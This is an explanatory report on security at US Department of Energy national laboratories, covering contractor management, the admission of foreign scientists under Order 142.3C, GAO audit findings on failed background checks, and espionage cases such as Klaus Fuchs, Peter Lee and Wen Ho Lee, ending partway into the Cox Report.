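# Open Science, Foreign Scientists and Contractor Management as Limits on Security at the US National Laboratories

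## What are the national laboratories, and why do foreign scientists work there?

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories. Their staff design nuclear weapons, run particle accelerators and supercomputers, and do research in fields from fusion to genomics. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, but at 16 of the laboratories the scientists work for a university, company or consortium that runs the site under a management and operating contract. Federal employees run the other one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works mainly on fossil fuels, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratories*.

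Three features of this system limit the security that the government can impose. Most of the laboratories' work is open science, which staff publish and discuss with outsiders, so sealing off a laboratory would stop much of the work it exists to do. Thousands of foreign nationals (people without US citizenship) visit the laboratories, use their instruments or hold jobs there. The people who must carry out security rules answer to a contractor, which in turn answers to the government.

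### Weapons, multipurpose and open laboratories

Three of the laboratories exist for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California between them invented every nuclear weapon in the US arsenal, according to *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018), an account of the University of California's part in the weapons programme. Sandia, with main sites in both states, works to keep the stockpile safe, secure and reliable. All three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency inside the Department of Energy. Their federally funded research came to $10.7 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, half the total for the department's 16 contractor-run laboratories, according to figures in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a report for Congress.

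Much of what these three must protect is classified information, which the government has formally judged would damage national security if released. Only people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their jobs may see it. Nuclear information has its own category, called Restricted Data. Under the Atomic Energy Act, this category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it as such.

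Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Argonne near Chicago and Brookhaven on Long Island are multipurpose laboratories, which do civilian science in many fields and some classified research. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) makes this distinction and also names seven laboratories that did only unclassified research with no bearing on weapons. One of them is Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory outside Chicago, which is usually more like a university physics department than like Los Alamos.

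| Laboratory | Kind, after the National Academies | Contractor | Federally funded research in fiscal 2024, from Gallo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | Weapons | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | $4.58 billion |
| Los Alamos | Weapons | Triad National Security | $3.92 billion |
| Lawrence Livermore | Weapons | Lawrence Livermore National Security | $2.19 billion |
| Oak Ridge | Multipurpose | UT-Battelle | $2.09 billion |
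| Argonne | Multipurpose | UChicago Argonne | $1.08 billion |
| Brookhaven | Multipurpose | Brookhaven Science Associates | $0.75 billion |
| SLAC | Open | Stanford University | $0.53 billion |
| Fermilab | Open | Fermi Forward Discovery Group | $0.42 billion |

Ten of the 17 laboratories come under the department's Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research. These ten house many of the department's user facilities: accelerators, reactors, powerful X-ray sources and supercomputers that outside scientists apply to use, on site or remotely. Such machines are expensive and scarce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024), researchers funded by other agencies or private companies also use them. User facilities therefore regularly bring in people whom the laboratories do not employ.

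Export controls apply even to laboratories that do no classified work. The government restricts the export of some unclassified technology, and US law treats releasing that technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to the person's own country. This is called a deemed export. A conversation at a laboratory in Illinois can therefore require an export licence, although the rule exempts lawful permanent residents.

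### How the Army came to hire a university

Contractor management and the reliance on foreign talent both go back to the atomic bomb project of the Second World War. In 1942 the experiments for a bomb were scattered across American universities. John Manley, the physicist who coordinated them, could not discuss them by telephone, and physicists in the middle of an experiment disliked writing letters (Seidel, 1992, *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*). Manley and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the theoretical work, wanted everyone in one place.

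General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, wanted that place to be a military laboratory. Some of the physicists whom Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi among them, balked at joining one. The compromise was a contract with the University of California, under which the scientists would work as civilians. It came late: by the time Groves and Oppenheimer met the secretary of the university's governing Regents, Robert Underhill, to negotiate terms in February 1943, they had already settled on the site, the equipment and the men. Nobody told Underhill or the Regents what the laboratory was for. Underhill heard only that it would never have more than 250 people. (By 1998 Los Alamos had about 6,900 contract employees.)

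That month, the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) divided the responsibility for security. James Conant was the government's senior scientist on the project. Oppenheimer, as scientific director, would answer for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. The Army's commander would keep out trespassers and oversee the guards, but they were to maintain whatever precautions the scientific director thought necessary. Under the letter's plan, the scientists would become commissioned officers in a second stage, starting in 1944 at the earliest, partly because of "the need for special conditions of security". That stage never came, and civilians continued to do the work.

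The University of California had meant to leave Los Alamos when the war ended. In 1946 its president, Robert Sproul, wished to "get rid of bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico". But the university stayed, began managing Livermore as well in 1952, and is still a partner in Triad, the consortium that now runs Los Alamos.

Congress was impressed by the speed of the bomb project and kept its contractor model. The government had lacked the necessary physics and engineering skills, and the 1946 law that created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission let the agency continue to hire them by contract. The Department of Energy inherited the practice in 1977, according to its *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025). The advantages have changed little since. Contractors are exempt from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring, which makes it easier for them to recruit scientists, and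 the department needs only a fraction of the staff it would otherwise employ. In exchange, the government has to oversee the people who handle its secrets through the terms of a contract.

The bomb project also employed many immigrants. Enrico Fermi came from Italy, Hans Bethe from Germany, Stanislaw Ulam from Poland, and Eugene Wigner, Leo Szilard, John von Neumann and Edward Teller from Hungary. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a body of outside advisers to the White House, thought the United States might never have completed the bomb without such people. But because the project was willing to use foreign talent, it also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who spied for the Soviet Union.

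Dependence on foreign scientists grew after the war. By the board's count, non-citizens earned 27 percent of US doctorates in science and engineering in 1985 and 40 percent in 1995. The National Academies, using 1996 data, put the share at about 52 percent. By either figure, a laboratory that hired only citizens would exclude many of the new scientists and engineers trained at American universities.

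### The visitors of 1998 and the case for having them

The department has traditionally classed foreign guests as visitors if they stay for up to about 30 days and as assignees if they stay longer, which in the 1990s could mean up to two years. The National Academies found that the three weapons laboratories received 6,398 foreign visitors and assignees in 1998, about 1,824 of them from sensitive countries. Staff of the three laboratories made 5,799 official trips abroad that year, including 1,814 to sensitive countries.

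The Department of Energy keeps its own list of sensitive countries, whose nationals get extra review for reasons of security, terrorism or weapons proliferation. The list does not ban them. China and India were both on it in 1999. The department's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), the order now in force, applies the category to any foreign national who was born in a listed country, is a citizen of one, or works for an institution of one. This includes a Canadian citizen born in China, unless that person is also a US citizen.

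Later totals, which look far larger, measure something different. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that about 40,000 foreign citizens gained access to the national laboratories in the 2023 fiscal year, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, according to the Washington Free Beacon. That count covers the whole system and includes people who received access only to information or technology and may never have entered a site. The definition of a foreign national has also changed, since the 2026 order includes permanent residents, whom the National Academies left out.

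Senator Mike Lee's office (2026) published a letter in which he and Senator Tom Cotton gave fiscal 2025 figures for Chinese nationals. Citing the department's data, the senators reported about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long assignments and 2,100 employees, along with more than 5,000 in-person or remote uses of user facilities. They called this a systemic exposure of the laboratories to an adversary. The figures can't be added together to give a number of people, because the last one counts uses, and one scientist can account for many.

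The fullest statement of the opposite view dates from 1999, when allegations that China had obtained nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories were followed by proposals for a moratorium on foreign visits. The National Academies' committee replied that the laboratories could not do their job in isolation. Perhaps 70 to 75 percent of the work at the weapons laboratories was unclassified. All the department's laboratories together did only 1 to 2 percent of the world's research and development, so their effectiveness depended on their ability to find and apply research done elsewhere.

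The committee thought this held for weapons research as well. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Since then, weapons scientists have had to judge the condition of an ageing stockpile from computer models and laboratory experiments, which draw on open international research in materials, nuclear physics, computing, hydrodynamics and lasers. The committee thought open exchange in fast-moving fields favours whichever country can exploit a new idea soonest, wherever the idea came from, and expected that country to be the United States.

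Some of the work required foreigners. In fusion research, both Europe and Japan were outspending the United States. Laboratory staff were helping Russia guard and account for its weapons-grade nuclear material, which required them to travel to Russia and host Russian colleagues in the United States. Arms control depended on similar exchanges, because a government that kept foreign inspectors and scientists out of its weapons laboratories could expect other governments to do the same.

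The laboratories also used open research to recruit good scientists, offering them projects related to the skills that classified work needs. The committee thought that few first-rate researchers would want to work entirely "behind the fence". John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, had made a similar case to Congress in 1998, in testimony that Pelfrey describes. He said that no laboratory could stay at the top without taking an active part in international science, and that foreign scientists at Los Alamos had no access to classified information in any case.

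These arguments explain the harm of closing the laboratories better than they assess the risk of leaving them open. The committee as a group had not seen the classified assessments, offered no independent judgment of the danger, and devoted most of its report to the benefits of contact. The 1 to 2 percent figure is a share of research across all fields, so it indicates how much the laboratories would miss if they were closed off. It does not measure their share of the world's knowledge of warhead design, which is surely far higher.

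Stronger support for foreign contact comes from a 1999 investigation of the laboratories by a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by the former senator Warren Rudman. The panel reviewed classified material and judged the department's record on secrecy the worst its members had ever encountered, but it still wanted the programme of foreign visits and assignments to continue. Foreign nationals at the weapons laboratories had contributed to many national security programmes, including nonproliferation, and the panel considered some of their contributions "all but irreplaceable". It did not accept, however, that gaining scientific knowledge inevitably meant losing secrets.

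## How is a foreign scientist admitted, and where have the checks failed?

Whether a laboratory can use foreign scientists without losing secrets depends partly on whom it lets in. The Department of Energy sets the terms in Order 142.3C, issued on 31 March 2026 to replace an order from 2021. The order covers only unclassified access, whether people visit in person or use the department's information remotely, and it applies to short visits too. Under the previous order, even a two-hour job interview on site was covered, according to the department's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Frequently Asked Questions*.

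Order 142.3C binds a laboratory's contractor through an attachment called the Contractor Requirements Document, which takes effect when it becomes part of the contract, not when the department issues the order. Adding it to the contract took two days at Fermilab, according to Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*. Until a laboratory's contract changes, the old version stays in force there.

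### From request to badge

Each foreign scientist needs a host, the laboratory employee responsible for the visit or appointment. In its request, the laboratory must identify the information or technology the scientist will use, the areas of the site involved, the reason, the dates and the department programme that will benefit. It must also state whether the work involves a sensitive subject. Sensitive subjects are unclassified topics that are export-controlled, that the department restricts on competitive grounds, or that belong to protected categories such as information about critical energy infrastructure.

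The admission process depends largely on the applicant's country. The strictest rules apply to applicants from state sponsors of terrorism and from what the department calls countries of risk, which in early 2022 were China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Belarus seems to have joined them since, judging by a December 2025 notice to colleagues from Jefferson Lab (2025), a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia. The sensitive countries list includes all of these and others. Employees of Berkeley Lab in California may read the list but not download or email it, according to the lab's *Accessing the Sensitive Countries List*.

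Most foreign researchers submit a CV. Applicants with ties to a country of risk or a state sponsor of terrorism answer a much longer questionnaire. They must list ten years of work history without gaps, recent PhD advisers, coauthors, patents and the journals they have refereed for. They must also disclose any money from a country-of-risk government in the past seven years, any service in its military or intelligence agencies, and any close relatives they know work for that government.

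Laboratory staff enter all this in the Foreign Access Central Tracking System, a national database open only to US citizens. The department's counterintelligence office then arranges an indices check, in which it asks agencies such as the FBI and CIA whether they already hold information about the person. The check therefore can't identify a spy whom no agency has noticed. A result is valid for two years.

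The department recommends filing a request 45 days ahead when the check has to finish before the scientist starts. Jefferson Lab lengthened its vetting period for countries of risk and state sponsors of terrorism from 7 days to 45. Fermilab's *FNAP Workflow* (2026) sets a lead time of 60 days for nationals of countries of risk and one to five days for nationals of non-sensitive countries. In exceptional or urgent cases, a laboratory can ask to consult counterintelligence officers instead of waiting for the check, but not for a job applicant.

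A US citizen must approve every request. The head of the department's field office for the site holds this power and can delegate it to the laboratory director. The director can delegate it to other laboratory employees, who cannot delegate it further. Many approvals can therefore come from the contractor's own staff. Counterintelligence officers advise on the risk but have no veto. If the approving official disagrees with them, the dispute goes to the field office and can then go to headquarters.

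Approval lasts at most two years if the visitor is a national of a sensitive country, will work on a sensitive subject or will enter the more secure areas. Otherwise, it lasts at most four years. Each site's security plan specifies where visitors need an escort. Nationals of sensitive countries may not directly supervise a contractor employee who holds a security clearance unless the head of the field office or the responsible headquarters office grants a two-year waiver. Even with a waiver, the supervisor gets no access to the employee's classified work.

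### One applicant and three requests

Suppose a Chinese citizen without a green card, which proves lawful permanent residence, applies for a research post at Los Alamos. The applicant's publications and references hardly matter, because a 2024 law bars citizens and agents of four "covered foreign nations" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories. The order repeats this ban in a section that overrides everything else in it.

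Los Alamos cannot grant a waiver itself. Only the Secretary of Energy or the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration can, one person at a time. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* requires the Secretary to certify to Congress at least 30 days in advance that admission serves national security and that the person will see no classified information or Restricted Data. The Secretary must also have consulted other agencies, and the background review must not have found an unreported tie to the military or intelligence services of a covered nation. A laboratory would need a very strong reason to request a waiver for a job applicant.

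The same person then applies to Oak Ridge for a post in a restricted field. The ban extends to weapons plants and sites that support naval nuclear propulsion, but not to an ordinary research building at Oak Ridge. The decision therefore depends on the Science and Technology Risk Matrix, which lists unclassified research areas that the department wants to protect for economic or competitive reasons and that neither classification nor export controls cover. Restricted fields are those marked red in the matrix.

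Oak Ridge and the department's field office first determine whether the post falls in a red area. If it does, the application can proceed only if the head of the field office agrees to pursue it. Someone must then write a justification of how the appointment benefits the United States. The request goes through the responsible offices at headquarters to an Under Secretary, who decides or names someone else to decide. The counterintelligence office must also complete a deeper background check with the intelligence agencies. In a field that the matrix does not restrict, the applicant would need only a completed indices check and the ordinary approval.

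The order exempts research under a user agreement at the department's civilian user facilities from matrix review, even in a red area. For a scientist seeking instrument time at the Oak Ridge neutron source, for example, admission therefore depends on the indices check. A Chinese citizen must wait for the result, but users from sensitive countries outside the strictest groups may start work before the agencies finish searching.

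So without an Under Secretary's consent, the same scientist could work on a restricted subject as a user but could not take a job in it. The order gives no reason for the difference. One plausible explanation is that users bring their own experiment and leave when it is over, while employees join the laboratory's research and stay for years.

The exemption does not help at a weapons laboratory, where the ban takes precedence. When the ban took effect on 15 April 2025, Los Alamos withdrew site and computer access from citizens of the four countries who already had approval, according to its *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*, a notice to users of its neutron facility. Kredo (2026) reported in August, in *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, that a bill before Congress would bar nationals of the four countries and Cuba from every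 national laboratory. All three requests would then be refused.

### Does a green card help?

A green card ought to exempt a scientist from the ban for the post at Los Alamos. The statute expressly leaves the department free to admit lawful permanent residents, an exemption that Ambrose (2024) noted before the bill passed. Los Alamos told its users that the ban did not affect permanent residents, and one of its job advertisements on Monster excludes citizens of the four countries only if they have no green card.

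The order bans "any citizen or agent" of the four nations, without the statute's exception for permanent residents. Read literally, it would keep a Chinese citizen with a green card out of Los Alamos unless the Secretary or the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration granted a waiver. The department could probably adopt such a rule, because the statute preserves its power to admit permanent residents but doesn't require it to use that power. But the order cites the statute and presents the ban as the statutory one, so it seems more likely that the drafters left out the exception by accident when they shortened the statute's wording.

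The order also omits the statute's limit on which facilities are covered. The statute covers only facilities, or parts of them, that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration's work, while the order covers any facility of a weapons laboratory except its public areas. A scientist whose case is borderline would benefit from getting the laboratory's interpretation in writing.

The order's extra checks can apply to people because of where they were born, but the ban applies only to citizens of a covered nation and to "agents", a term that neither the statute nor the order defines. A Canadian citizen born in China therefore gets the extra checks but falls outside the ban unless the person counts as an agent.

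Outside the ban, permanent residence does little to ease the checks on a foreign scientist. In its answers about the previous order, the department said it wanted permanent residents to take part in its science, but with an extra layer of review until they became citizens. The current order's main concession is to permanent residents who are nationals of state sponsors of terrorism. A local official can approve them, while a first request from other nationals of those countries goes to the Secretary or one of a few senior deputies.

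### What auditors found in 1988

Earlier versions of the order also provided for indices checks, security plans and reviews of sensitive subjects. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined how far the weapons laboratories and the department applied them. GAO's *Major Weaknesses in Foreign Visitor Controls at Weapons Laboratories* (1988) covered January 1986 to September 1987, when about 6,700 foreign nationals visited the three laboratories. The auditors read the files on 181 visitors from communist countries and 637 from other sensitive countries, about nine in ten of all such visitors, so sampling error can't explain the results.

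Of the 181 people from communist countries, 176 needed an indices check. The department never obtained the results for 119 of them, and it got the results for another 51 during or after the visit. Only 6 checks were complete before the visitor arrived. The rules were looser for the other sensitive countries, which included India, Israel and Pakistan. Only 77 of the 637 visitors from these countries needed a check, and 14 of those checks were complete in time.

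As a result, the laboratories admitted people whom US agencies already had reason to watch. One visitor spent several days at a laboratory, and six weeks later the department learned of the visitor's connection with a foreign intelligence service. The department turned down another visitor, but he still met laboratory staff off site, got into a different federal facility and, with help from the laboratory host, watched his own program run on a supercomputer.

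Much of the failure was administrative. The department's Albuquerque office, which oversaw Los Alamos and Sandia, did not request 138 of the 143 checks that GAO found missing at those labs. When an office did request a check, the intelligence agencies could take more than six months to reply, while some visit requests arrived less than three weeks before the visit. The rules also let officials approve a visit before the results came back. In August 1986 the San Francisco office, which oversaw Livermore, tried to end this practice for visitors from communist countries by requiring the results before approval. Of the next 30 such visitors, 2 had a completed check, 15 received a waiver, and 13 were admitted with neither.

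Laboratories also approved visits without the required authority. The department had delegated routine approvals to them, but only to officials at deputy director level or above. At Los Alamos, GAO looked at 100 visitors from non-sensitive countries and found that group leaders and their deputies, at least five levels too low, had approved 62. Sandia approved 11 of its 22 visits from communist countries without authority to do so, and one of those visitors had suspected links to a foreign intelligence service.

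The laboratories did no better at spotting sensitive subjects, flagging only one of the 818 visits. GAO found at least 37 more on topics that the department's own order listed as sensitive, such as laser methods of enriching uranium and inertial confinement fusion, which uses lasers or particle beams to set off tiny fusion explosions and is relevant to weapons. Headquarters reviewed 15 of the 37, but only because the visitors came from communist countries. Laboratory officials replied that the list was vague. Los Alamos asked its classification staff instead, and generally treated any topic they found to be unclassified as open for discussion. This defeated the purpose of the list, which was to catch unclassified topics that could still help a weapons programme.

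Department officials thought GAO overstated the importance of indices checks. They argued that a check turns up only what an agency already knows, so they assumed that every foreign visitor posed a risk and relied mainly on security plans and on reports that hosts wrote after the visits. The argument is reasonable, but GAO could find only 89 of 248 required security plans and about a quarter of the host reports.

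### The exception of 1994

The average number of foreign visits to the weapons laboratories rose by more than half between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. GAO gave Congress a count of the visitors in September 1996 and followed it a year later with a full review, *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997).

The stricter order in force by then required a completed check before any national of a sensitive country began a stay of more than 30 days. But the checks were expensive and caused backlogs, and some visits had fallen through while a laboratory waited. Headquarters therefore granted Los Alamos and Sandia a partial exception, which the two laboratories put into effect in August 1994. They then had to request checks only for people who would enter a security area or discuss a sensitive subject. Livermore did not ask for an exception.

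| Laboratory | Visits from sensitive countries, 1994 to 1996 | Indices checks obtained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 2,714 | 139 | 5% |
| Sandia | 1,156 | 53 | 5% |
| Livermore | 1,602 | 700 | 44% |

The difference was even larger for visitors from China. Livermore obtained checks on 39 percent of them, Los Alamos on 2 percent and Sandia on 1 percent.

GAO documented 13 people with suspected intelligence connections who entered Los Alamos or Sandia without a background check. The true number was probably higher. About 4 percent of the checks the department did obtain on sensitive-country visitors turned up derogatory information. At that rate, about 150 of the roughly 3,700 unchecked visits to Los Alamos and Sandia would have been by people with such information on file. This is only a rough estimate, because most of the checks came from Livermore and one person could make several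 visits. GAO could not confirm that any of the 13 had harmed US security.

The exception also depended on a judgement that the laboratories made badly. At Los Alamos and Sandia, a visitor who stayed out of security areas needed a check only if the subject of the visit was sensitive, and in practice the host decided whether it was. The offices that processed requests had no technical experts and generally took the host's word. The three laboratories identified 72 visits on sensitive subjects between January 1994 and July 1996. GAO examined 167 others and found many that were or might have been on sensitive subjects. One was an assignment at Los Alamos for a scientist from an Indian defence facility to study compounds of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons.

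Inertial confinement fusion was on the department's list, but laboratories around the world studied it and published their results, so hosts saw little point in reporting conversations about it. The department's export control officials answered that sensitivity depends on the listener. The same information can be harmless to one country and fill a gap in another's weapons programme, and a host cannot tell which.

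Most foreign visitors worked in controlled areas, which held no classified work but could hold sensitive information. Some could enter these areas unescorted at any hour. At one laboratory, staff had left boxes marked "sensitive materials" in a hallway that foreign visitors could use.

The department accepted all of GAO's recommendations but repeated that the auditors overrated background checks. Officials rarely refused anyone because of a bad result and were more likely to add an escort, shorten the visit or limit the subjects for discussion. That is a reasonable use of background checks, but it depends on timing, because officials can't take any of these precautions after the visitor has left.

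### What the 2026 order fixes and what it leaves to the host

Congress acted first with *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*, a section of the U.S. Code that from October 1999 barred the Secretary of Energy from admitting a citizen of a sensitive country to the non-public parts of a national laboratory without a completed background review. For many years afterward, the department's rules were still looser for its civilian laboratories than for its weapons laboratories. The table compares how the department's last two orders treat work on non-sensitive subjects in ordinary areas.

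| Applicant | Previous order | Order 142.3C |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-country national at a weapons laboratory | Result before access | Result before access, with the ban on top for citizens of covered nations |
| Country-of-risk national at a civilian laboratory | Request before access | Result before access |
| National of another sensitive country, employed by or visiting a civilian laboratory | Request before access | Result before access |
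| National of another sensitive country, using a civilian user facility | Request before access | Result may follow access |
| National of a non-sensitive country | No check | No check |

The change began before the department signed the order. Berkeley Lab told staff that from 8 December 2025 visitors from sensitive countries would need the department's approval to come on site, which might take up to 60 days. Jefferson Lab announced that checks on nationals of countries of risk had to be complete before they arrived, "with no exceptions".

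Several provisions address failures that GAO reported. In 1988 the department had a watch list of foreign organisations with suspected links to nuclear weapons work, but it had never sent the list to its field offices, and 65 visitors came from organisations on it. Counterintelligence officers must now check every request against a list of organisations of concern, and must advise on every national of a country of risk before approval. Publication is no longer an excuse on sensitive subjects, because the exemption for published research does not cover them.

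The agencies are still slow. Congress has urged them to finish reviews for the weapons laboratories within 15 days, but this deadline is non-binding, and the civilian laboratories plan for three or four times as long. Because of the order, a late check now usually makes the visitor wait, whereas in the 1980s the visitor was admitted unchecked.

The department can still grant exceptions like the one of 1994, because Order 142.3C allows exemptions through the department's general procedure for directives. At the weapons laboratories, an exemption could no longer remove the check for citizens of sensitive countries, because the statute requires that check in any area that supports the nuclear weapons agency. At civilian laboratories, the requirement comes from the order, and the laboratories have the same reasons to want an exemption that Los Alamos and Sandia had.

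Hosts still have to understand their visitors' work, watch for suspicious behaviour and report it. The order requires only that the number of foreign nationals per host be "reasonable", and Berkeley Lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual* limits each host to 20 visitors on site at once. Few scientists could closely follow what 20 visitors are doing while also running their own research.

Hosts, who are often the people who most want the visitor to come, also supply much of the information officials use to decide whether a subject is sensitive. The definition of a sensitive subject is clearer than in the 1990s because it refers to export rules, the red areas of the matrix and named categories of protected information. But somebody still has to match each project to those lists, and Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* includes advice for staff who are unsure about their own. Livermore and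 Sandia began having an expert review visit requests in 1996, during GAO's audit, and every laboratory must now arrange expert reviews under a plan that the department approves.

A wrong answer matters less than it used to for a Chinese or Russian applicant, because the indices check happens regardless. It matters more for a scientist from a country not on the list, because the order requires no indices check if the host describes the subject as non-sensitive, the work is in an ordinary area and the laboratory's reviewers agree.

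## What secrets were lost, and did foreign visitors take them?

Visitors with suspected intelligence links entered the weapons laboratories, but nobody has publicly shown that any of them left with a classified weapon design. Apart from Klaus Fuchs, the suspects in the main public cases were American scientists whose jobs gave them access to secrets. Investigators never found who was responsible for the loss that caused the most alarm, that of design details of the W-88 warhead.

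| Person | Citizenship and position | How information left | What the case established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born British citizen, in the British team at Los Alamos | He passed bomb secrets to Soviet agents | Confession and conviction in Britain, 1950 |
| Livermore suspect | Taiwan-born US scientist | Unknown | Dismissal, but no charges |
| Peter Lee | Taiwan-born US citizen, formerly at Los Alamos | He talked to weapons scientists in China | Guilty plea, 1997: passing classified defence information, and a false statement |
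| Wen Ho Lee | Taiwan-born US citizen at Los Alamos | He copied files onto tapes, with no evidence that anyone else got them | Guilty plea, 2000: one count of unlawfully keeping defence information |
| Turab Lookman | Indian-born US citizen at Los Alamos | Prosecutors alleged no loss of secrets | Guilty plea, 2020: a false statement about a Chinese recruitment programme |

### From Fuchs to Peter Lee

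The National Academies call Fuchs a German national, while the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes him as a naturalised British citizen. He fled Nazi Germany, became British in 1942 and came to Los Alamos with the British scientific delegation, so he was a foreigner there, but Britain had vetted him. At least two American-born employees of wartime Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union.

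The first public case involving China concerned Livermore. Journalists reported in 1990 that China had stolen data in the late 1970s or early 1980s on the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. China tested such a bomb in 1988. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the allegations up to 2006, the FBI investigated a Livermore scientist for two years and he lost his job, but there was too little evidence to charge him.

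Peter Lee, who then worked at Los Alamos, travelled to China in January 1985 and told nuclear scientists there classified details of his research, which used lasers to simulate miniature thermonuclear explosions. In May 1997, when he worked at the aerospace company TRW, he lectured in Beijing on detecting submarines by radar and did not disclose the lectures to US officials. The FBI had been investigating him since 1990 but found no incriminating evidence until he made admissions in a series of interviews in 1997.

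Lee was sentenced to a year in a halfway house. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, partly because the Energy Secretary had declassified the laser information in 1993 and partly because the Navy did not want the radar work discussed in open court. His lawyer said Lee was not a spy and had made mistakes while trying to help Chinese colleagues and improve his standing in China. Whatever his motive, Lee's disclosures on a trip abroad are the clearest example since Fuchs of a laboratory scientist giving secrets to a foreign weapons programme.

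### The W-88 and Wen Ho Lee

The W-88 is a compact thermonuclear warhead that the US Navy carries on its Trident II submarine missiles. In 1995 a stranger approached the CIA outside China and handed over a Chinese document, classified secret, that contained design information on the W-88 and technical details of other US warheads. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the stranger. It is still unclear why China would reveal what it knew. The Congressional Research Service records theories that China wanted to make its nuclear deterrent more credible, or that it hoped to set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States.

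Department of Energy investigators compared the people who had worked on the W-88 warhead with those who had travelled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. By the spring of 1995 they had a suspect, Wen Ho Lee, who wrote computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions at Los Alamos. The FBI took up the case but had only one or two agents on it in 1996.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board pointed out that the Chinese document described seven warheads, but the government investigated the loss of only one. The government also considered only bomb designers at the laboratories as possible sources, and looked at only a four-year period. Key information on the W-88 had been available to many military and government organisations since at least 1983, and private contractors also had warhead data of the kind in the document. An inquiry that began with the travel records of laboratory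 staff could not have found a leak from any of these other sources.

Lee had given investigators some reason for suspicion. He said two Chinese weapons scientists came to his hotel room during an approved trip to China in 1988 and asked about detonation points in a warhead. He said he told them he didn't know and didn't want to discuss it, but he did not report the conversation for ten years. Even so, by January 1999 the FBI's Albuquerque office doubted that he was the source of the W-88 leak. Los Alamos fired him in March, as newspapers were reporting the case.

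The FBI had meanwhile found evidence in Lee's office that in 1993 and 1994 he had moved files on nuclear weapon design and testing from the classified computer system to an unclassified one and copied them onto portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997. Seven of the ten tapes were missing. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling the information. It did not charge him with giving the information to anyone, but 39 of the counts fell under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a possible life sentence. He spent the next nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement.

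Prosecutors called the files the "crown jewels" of the US nuclear programme. At a hearing in August 2000, John Richter, a veteran weapons expert, testified for the defence that 99 percent of the information was publicly available and that the real crown jewels were the data from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests. Lee's lawyers showed that the laboratory formally classified the files as secret or confidential only after it fired him. When he copied them, they had a lower marking for bulky scientific data, which still required protection. At the same hearing, an FBI agent admitted that he had testified inaccurately about Lee's honesty.

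The *Transcript of Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000) shows that the case ended on 13 September with Lee pleading guilty to one count. He admitted that in 1994 he had used an unsecured computer to copy a national defence file onto a tape, knowing he was not allowed to have the tape outside his division's secure area. He also swore that he had never passed the tapes or files to anyone or intended to. The government dropped the other 58 counts, and Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served.

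Parker apologized to Lee but did not declare him innocent. He told Lee that the crime was serious, that a jury might have convicted him and that 278 days was not an unjust sentence. He objected to the detention before trial, saying that Lee had been "terribly wronged" by the conditions in jail and that the executive branch had led the judge astray by arguing that releasing Lee would endanger the nation. He also noted that the government agreed to free Lee shortly before it was due to give the court a large volume of documents. Because of the plea deal, the government never had to hand them over.

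In *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh*, the FBI's director argued that the bargain offered the best chance to find out what had happened to the codes. Lee told investigators he had thrown the tapes away, and agents searched a New Mexico landfill without finding them. The missing tapes leave some uncertainty about what became of the information, but they are not evidence that China received it.

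The case also did not explain the W-88 leak. In late 1999 the FBI traced errors in the Chinese document to one of the organisations that assemble the weapons, which may have included Sandia, its contractor Lockheed Martin and the Navy. A year later the investigation had moved largely to the Pentagon and its contractors. In a Justice Department review, the prosecutor Randy Bellows found that the FBI had spent years "investigating the wrong crime".

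### How much did China gain?

Two public reports in 1999 tried to establish what China had taken. The first came from a bipartisan House committee under Representative Christopher Cox, which Congress had set up to examine technology transfers to China, especially through satellite launches. The committee took up the warheads late in its inquiry. According to the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, the committee's staff learned of the loss of W-88 information in mid-October 1998, and the committee heard testimony on it at two hearings, in November and December. It approved its classified report before the end of the year.

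In the public version of its report, released in May 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on the neutron bomb and seven US warheads, including every type then deployed on a ballistic missile. It judged that the thefts had saved China years of work and given it design information on a par with America's own, and that Chinese intelligence almost certainly still had access to the laboratories.

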